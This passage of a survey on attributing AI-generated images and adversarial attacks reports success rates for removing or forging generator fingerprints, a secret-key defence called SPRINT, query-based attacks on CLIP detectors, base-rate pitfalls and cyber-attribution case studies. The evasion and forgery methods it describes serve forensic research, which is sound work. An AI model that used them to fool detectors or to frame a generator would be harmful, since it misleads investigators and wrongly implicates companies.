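| What the method examines | Accuracy, unaltered images | Removal, full | Removal, list | Removal, JPEG | Removal, resizing | Forgery, full | Forgery, list |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Features learned by a ResNet50 | 98.5 | 100 | 78.2 | 34.2 | 49.0 | 99.6 | 5.7 |
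| Frequency statistics of small blocks | 94.9 | 100 | 92.7 | 45.5 | 81.2 | 98.9 | 14.0 |
| Co-occurrence matrices | 91.0 | 97.5 | 84.8 | 46.2 | 51.4 | 51.6 | 11.3 |
| How fast fine detail fades in the spectrum | 79.0 | 99.1 | 99.8 | 48.3 | 98.6 | 25.5 | 25.5 |
| Noise left after denoising | 66.7 | 100 | 9.6 | 4.1 | 5.0 | 97.9 | 0.5 |
| Distance from real photographs, in pixels | 63.8 | 91.4 | 2.3 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 16.4 | 0.0 |

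The two methods that best resisted attackers without full knowledge were also the least accurate of the six on unaltered images. Co-occurrence matrices, which Goebel and colleagues used to identify attack algorithms, did badly against attackers who knew only the candidates. RED methods that use these matrices may therefore be vulnerable too, although the matrices might behave differently when the trace comes from a perturbation.

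Forgery is harder than removal because the image must get one particular wrong label out of eleven, while any of the eleven is enough for removal. With only two candidate generators, there is just one wrong label, so the two attacks are the same. The forgery figures are averages over randomly chosen targets, and some generators were easier to imitate than others. Yao and Juarez found that generators whose fingerprints were hard to remove tended to be easy to imitate, and that this group generally included diffusion models and autoencoders.

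Removing traces can also shift blame to the wrong generator. All 14 methods assign every image to one of the 12 generators, so they attribute an image that no longer matches its true source to a different generator, though usually with low confidence.

Part of a fingerprint may remain even after a successful removal. Yu and colleagues found that a classifier could recover much of its accuracy after further training on altered images, and Yao and Juarez accept that enough of the fingerprint may remain for other methods to use. They also suspect that hiding a fingerprint leaves a detectable pattern of its own. An image altered with PGD to fool an identification method is an adversarial example, so a RED classifier might recognise the alteration even if it couldn't identify the generator. Yao and Juarez left this to later work.

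### Compression, resizing and re-recording

The ordinary edits in the table were very mild. Yao and Juarez saved images as JPEG files at quality 95, or shrank them to 90% of their size and enlarged them again. They also tried slight blurring and faint noise. Resizing alone defeated the spectrum method almost every time.

The ResNet50 classifier's results varied widely between runs. Its removal rate under JPEG compression averaged 34%, with a standard deviation of 57 points, so some trained copies must have been almost immune while others failed on nearly every image. Testing one copy would therefore be a poor guide to how another would perform, even with the same design and training data.

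In the University of Edinburgh's *Deepfake detection techniques vulnerable to attack study finds* (2026), Kai Yao says many of these methods might fail as soon as someone shares or edits an image. According to the article, forged fingerprints could also lead people to blame companies for harmful images their systems never made.

An investigator also can't infer tampering from a failed identification, because a website that resizes uploads can cause the same error as an attacker who resizes the file on purpose.

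Re-recording, such as photographing an image on a screen or in print, is a more severe change. The Edinburgh tests did not include it, and the speech studies that played attacks through loudspeakers did not check whether a classifier could still identify the algorithm. Re-recording is likely to damage signatures more than fingerprints, because the perturbation is often only a few pixel levels and a camera adds noise, blur and a new perspective. But attacks designed for the physical world, such as Brown and colleagues' printed patch, have to survive being photographed to work.

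### A check with a secret key

An attacker who knows the identification method can use its gradient, so one defence is to keep part of the method secret. Yao and Juarez (2025), in *SPRINT*, do this as follows:

1. From a secret key and the generator's name, the investigator computes a list of 32 positions. A colour picture 256 pixels square has 196,608 possible positions, one for each colour value.
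2. The investigator trains a network on that generator's images to output the values at the 32 positions. The network takes in the whole picture but has to reduce it to 512 numbers first, so it can't simply copy the values. It has to learn how the pixels in that generator's images depend on one another.
3. The investigator repeats this for every candidate, with a different list of positions for each.
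4. Each network predicts its secret values in the questioned image. The generator whose network has the smallest average squared error is the likely source.

For example, if the networks for three generators have errors of 0.012, 0.031 and 0.027, the method picks the first generator. An attacker who knows everything except the key can guess 32 positions and train a similar network. But that network learns a different task, so changes that mislead it seldom mislead the investigator's network.

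On the same 12 generators, SPRINT identified 99.2% of unaltered images. Attackers using guessed keys removed the fingerprint in 0.5% of cases and forged another in 0.1%, although they could now change each value by about 13 levels. When the ResNet50 classifier was retested under the same limit, removal succeeded every time and forgery succeeded 99.3% of the time.

That comparison exaggerates SPRINT's advantage, because the attackers had the actual ResNet50 classifier but only guesses about SPRINT. A fairer comparison uses attackers who trained their own image classifier and had access to neither method. Their removal attacks succeeded 89.8% of the time against the ResNet50 and 1.0% against SPRINT, and their forgery attacks succeeded 6.1% and 0.2% of the time. None of the four ordinary edits defeated SPRINT in more than 1.3% of cases, although those edits were as mild as before.

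The method also works when the candidates are very similar. It identified the source of 98.8% of images from six versions of StyleGAN2 that differed only in the amount of training data and in how the developers varied that data.

To measure how much depends on secrecy, Yao and Juarez gave attackers some of the true positions:

| Positions known to the attacker | Removal succeeds | Forgery succeeds |
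|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5% | 0.1% |
| 8 of 32 | 1.2% | 0.2% |
| 16 of 32 | 16.4% | 3.2% |
| 24 of 32 | 28.6% | 5.5% |
| All 32 | 68.9% | 36.9% |

Leaking a few positions does little harm, but leaking half of them does a lot. Hiding part of an existing fingerprint was much less effective. Hiding 31 of the 63 numbers in the block-frequency method reduced its accuracy from 93.6% to 77.1%, and attackers who used only the visible numbers still removed the fingerprint 76% of the time.

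SPRINT needs a separate network for each candidate, so it suits a known list of generators, not the whole internet. The tests used only faces. Secrecy is also a problem in a dispute, because someone accused based on the result can't check it without the secret positions. The investigator could disclose the positions for one generator, but would then have to train a new network with a new key each time.

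### Attackers who can ask questions

The attackers in the SPRINT tests never tested altered images on the investigator's system. In *Can Pixels Alone Reveal Image Origin?*, Kai Yao (2026) studied attackers who could query their targets. The targets were public classifiers that use CLIP, a network trained to match images with text, to separate real photographs from the output of several diffusion models. The attackers sent up to 7,200 images, trained a copy of the classifier on its answers, and attacked the copy.

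| What the system reveals | Share of altered images accepted as the chosen source |
|---|---|
| Scores for every source | 100% |
| One score | 91–100% |
| Only the name of the likeliest source | 75–100% |
| Only "yes" or "no" | 100% |
| "Yes", "no" or no answer | 0–9% |

The ranges cover three classifiers, except in the test with only "yes" or "no", which used two. Allowing the system to withhold an answer helped a great deal, though Kai Yao does not treat the low figures as proof of robustness. More training raised a classifier's accuracy on unaltered images from 52% to 87%, but attackers who could change each pixel value by 2 levels still succeeded at least 97% of the time.

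SPRINT was not among the systems in this test, and its hidden positions should make it harder to copy. Kai Yao gives a formula for how much a secret can help. Suppose that each reply is one of M options, and that any fixed altered image would fool at most a share ρ of the possible keys. After q queries, the attacker's chance of success is at most

M^q · ρ

If ρ is one in a million and the only replies are "yes" and "no", ten queries give a chance of at most about 0.1%. After twenty, the formula gives more than 100%, so it guarantees nothing. Twenty queries may not be enough in practice, but an investigator who wants the guarantee can answer very few questions from strangers.

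There is also a limit that secrecy can't change. Kai Yao proves that for any check based only on the image, the best possible gap between acceptance of true images and acceptance of altered ones equals

the smallest value of ½ · Σ |P(x) − Q(x)|

Here P(x) is how often the target source produces image x, and Q(x) is how often x results when an attacker alters images from another source. The attacker chooses the alterations that minimize the sum.

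Suppose a trace can have only the values 1, 2 and 3. Generator A produces 1 in 60% of its images and 2 in 40%. Generator B produces 2 and 3 equally often. Without edits, the formula gives ½ · (60 + 10 + 50) = 60 points. An attacker who can shift the value by one step changes B's 2s to 1s and its 3s to 2s, so half of B's images now have the value 1 and half have the value 2. The formula then gives ½ · (10 + 10) = 10 points. Even with a secret key, the best check would accept A's images only ten percentage points more often than B's altered ones.

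Kai Yao calculated this limit only for artificial images of six black or white pixels. The limit for real pictures is unknown, so SPRINT's results may be close to the best possible or well short of it.

### When attacks are rare

A low error rate can mislead an investigator even if nobody hides a trace. Suppose a system checks 100,000 inputs, of which 100 are attacks. It catches 98 of the attacks and wrongly flags 1.2% of the other 99,900 inputs, or about 1,199. Only 98 of the 1,297 flagged inputs, just under 8%, are then attacks.

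Yao and Juarez give the general formula. If π is the share of inputs that are attacked, t the share of attacks caught, and f the share of harmless inputs wrongly flagged, the share of flagged inputs that are really attacks is

π · t / (π · t + (1 − π) · f)

With t at 98% and f at 1.2%, the result depends almost entirely on how common attacks are:

| Inputs that are attacked | Flagged inputs that are attacks |
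|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 98.8% |
| 1 in 10 | 90.1% |
| 1 in 100 | 45.2% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 7.6% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.8% |

Identifying the tool makes the problem worse. A closed-set classifier without a class for benign inputs would assign an attack algorithm to all 1,297 flagged inputs in the example. Even if it labeled every real attack correctly, more than nine in ten of its labels would be on benign inputs.

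A second check could help. If it had the same error rates as the first system and its mistakes were independent, both would flag about 96 attacks and 14 harmless inputs, so 87% of the inputs flagged by both would be real attacks. But two checks of the same file often make the same mistakes, because an unusual camera or heavy compression could easily trigger both.

Starting with inputs that are already suspicious usually works better. If a bank has traced a fraud to 200 uploaded images and half of them are attacked, the system would flag 98 of the 100 attacks and about one harmless image. Methods for identifying tools therefore seem better suited to investigating a known incident than to searching all incoming inputs.

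### From the tool to the person

Correctly identifying the tool does not reveal who used it. Dotter and colleagues made their attacks by adapting CleverHans, a public software library, and they note that attackers can download and modify such tools, and even the models. Someone who wants to incriminate another group may not need to forge anything. They can run the group's code with the same settings and the same public source model, and the signature will be genuine. A secret key does not protect against this, because there is no false trace to find. Similarly, anyone who has downloaded Stable Diffusion could have made an image that really came from it.

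Matching an attack to a tool is strong evidence of who carried it out only if few other attackers use that tool and the classifier very rarely reports it by mistake. Suppose that other evidence gives a 10% chance that a certain group carried out an attack, and that this group always uses one tool. If half of all other attackers use it too, a match raises the chance only to 18%. If just one in 500 uses it, the chance rises to 98%. But if the classifier also wrongly reports this tool for 5% of other attacks, the 98% falls to 68%.

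*Attributing Cyber Attacks* (Rid and Buchanan, 2014) describes how investigators of computer intrusions deal with the same difficulty. It divides their work into three levels: technical (how the attack worked), operational (the attack's overall design and the attacker's profile), and strategic (who was responsible and why). Uncertainty usually grows from one level to the next because the later questions are further from the physical evidence. RED works mostly at the technical level.

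They argue that attribution is a matter of degree and that it improves with the range of sources. Their cases show several kinds of evidence:

| Evidence | Example | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Code | The Duqu and Stuxnet malware shared modules that were not widely available | Many groups use common modules |
| Working hours | Hackers' servers kept Shanghai office hours, with a break for lunch | Easy to fake |
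| Language | The Careto spyware contained Spanish slang and came from computers with Spanish settings | Easy to fake |
| Servers and domain names | US prosecutors cited them in charges against five Chinese army officers | The computers may belong to someone else |
| Personal accounts | A hacker's user name led to photographs of a military building | Security companies disagree about its value |

The last example shows that an investigation may have to go far beyond the attack itself. A researcher at the security company CrowdStrike found the name "cpyy" in several intrusions and used registration records to connect it to a man called Chen Ping. Chen's online albums included photographs of military hats and an office building. The researcher used these to locate the headquarters of a Chinese army unit in Shanghai, an address that the malicious code could not have supplied.

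Governments can use still more sources. In the Moonlight Maze case of the late 1990s, foreign spies broke into US defence and research networks. Investigators began with the digital traces, then added intercepted communications, human informants and aerial or satellite pictures of suspected buildings. According to Rid and Buchanan, the evidence from outside the networks made it possible to attribute the intrusions to the Russian government with reasonable certainty.

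Even crude false evidence can mislead investigators for a while. The hackers who attacked the French broadcaster TV5Monde in 2015 called themselves the "Cyber Caliphate" and claimed to support Islamic State. French authorities quickly accepted that explanation, as OODA Loop's *It's 2024 time to have attribution standards in cyberspace* (2024) recounts, but several months later a fuller investigation pointed to the Russian military. Rid and Buchanan warn that investigators may read ambiguous evidence as support for the culprit they already suspect, which can make such mistakes more likely.

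None of the RED studies reports a real incident in which investigators identified an attacker from a signature. Dotter and colleagues mention attacks on Tesla's driving software, Amazon's Alexa and Microsoft's Azure, but these were demonstrations by researchers. The value of a signature in a real investigation is therefore still open to debate.

### Skill as a clue

DARPA hoped that an attacker's tools would also indicate how skilled the attacker was. Guitton and Korzak (2013), in *The Sophistication Criterion For Attribution*, dispute the further inference that a sophisticated attack must come from a state, arguing that sophistication may not be enough to determine where an attack came from. Guitton (2017), in the slides for a talk also called *Attributing Cyber Attacks*, adds that non-technical elements can matter more than technical ones.

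The word "sophistication" is unclear. A paper from Harvard's Belfer Center remarks that "if everyone is sophisticated, no one is", and raises the question of what people gain by using the label. A company that has lost its customers' data, for instance, has an obvious reason to call the intruder sophisticated. OODA Loop notes that analysts also praise the sophistication of state hackers even as they explain that carelessness gave them away.

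Public software makes the inference from tool to attacker particularly weak for adversarial examples. The Carlini-Wagner attack is among the most elaborate algorithms in this field, but a beginner can run it from a library with a few lines of code. The algorithm's complexity reflects the skill of its developers, who may have no connection with the attack.

States can also hire independent hackers to carry out attacks. Before examining the attack itself, *Honing Cyber Attribution* proposes narrowing the list of suspects by asking which states have the capacity and the incentive to delegate attacks this way. The tools used in a delegated attack may reveal the hackers' habits but very little about the state that hired them.

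### Linking attacks without naming anyone

Supporters of RED can reply that a tool match doesn't have to identify a person to be useful. For example, researchers were reasonably certain that whoever wrote Stuxnet had also written Duqu, even though they didn't know who that was. A link of this kind lets investigators combine what they know about separate incidents. One victim may have only an altered image, while another has server logs or a payment record. If the same attacker was responsible for both incidents, those records become evidence in the first case too.

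Two attacks made with an identical private toolchain could come from different attackers who share a supplier. The security company FireEye, in a report that Rid and Buchanan cite, described "digital quartermasters" who provide the same software to several hacking groups.

Chance matches are also a problem because the number of comparisons grows much faster than the number of incidents. Two hundred incidents make 19,900 pairs. If almost all of them are unrelated, a method that wrongly matches 1% of unrelated pairs will produce about 200 false links. AdvEst's equal error rates for speech would produce about 1,000 false links for known attacks and 5,800 for unseen ones. Comparing several files from each incident should reduce the errors, unless the files all share the same misleading feature.

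Combining several properties of the toolchain would help more. Suppose that 30% of attackers use PGD, 10% use a particular source model, and 5% use a particular unusual step size. If these choices are independent, only about one attacker in 670 makes all three, so a match on all three is far stronger evidence than a match on the algorithm alone. In practice, the choices are often correlated, because everyone who copies the same example code and keeps its default settings will have the same algorithm, model and step size.
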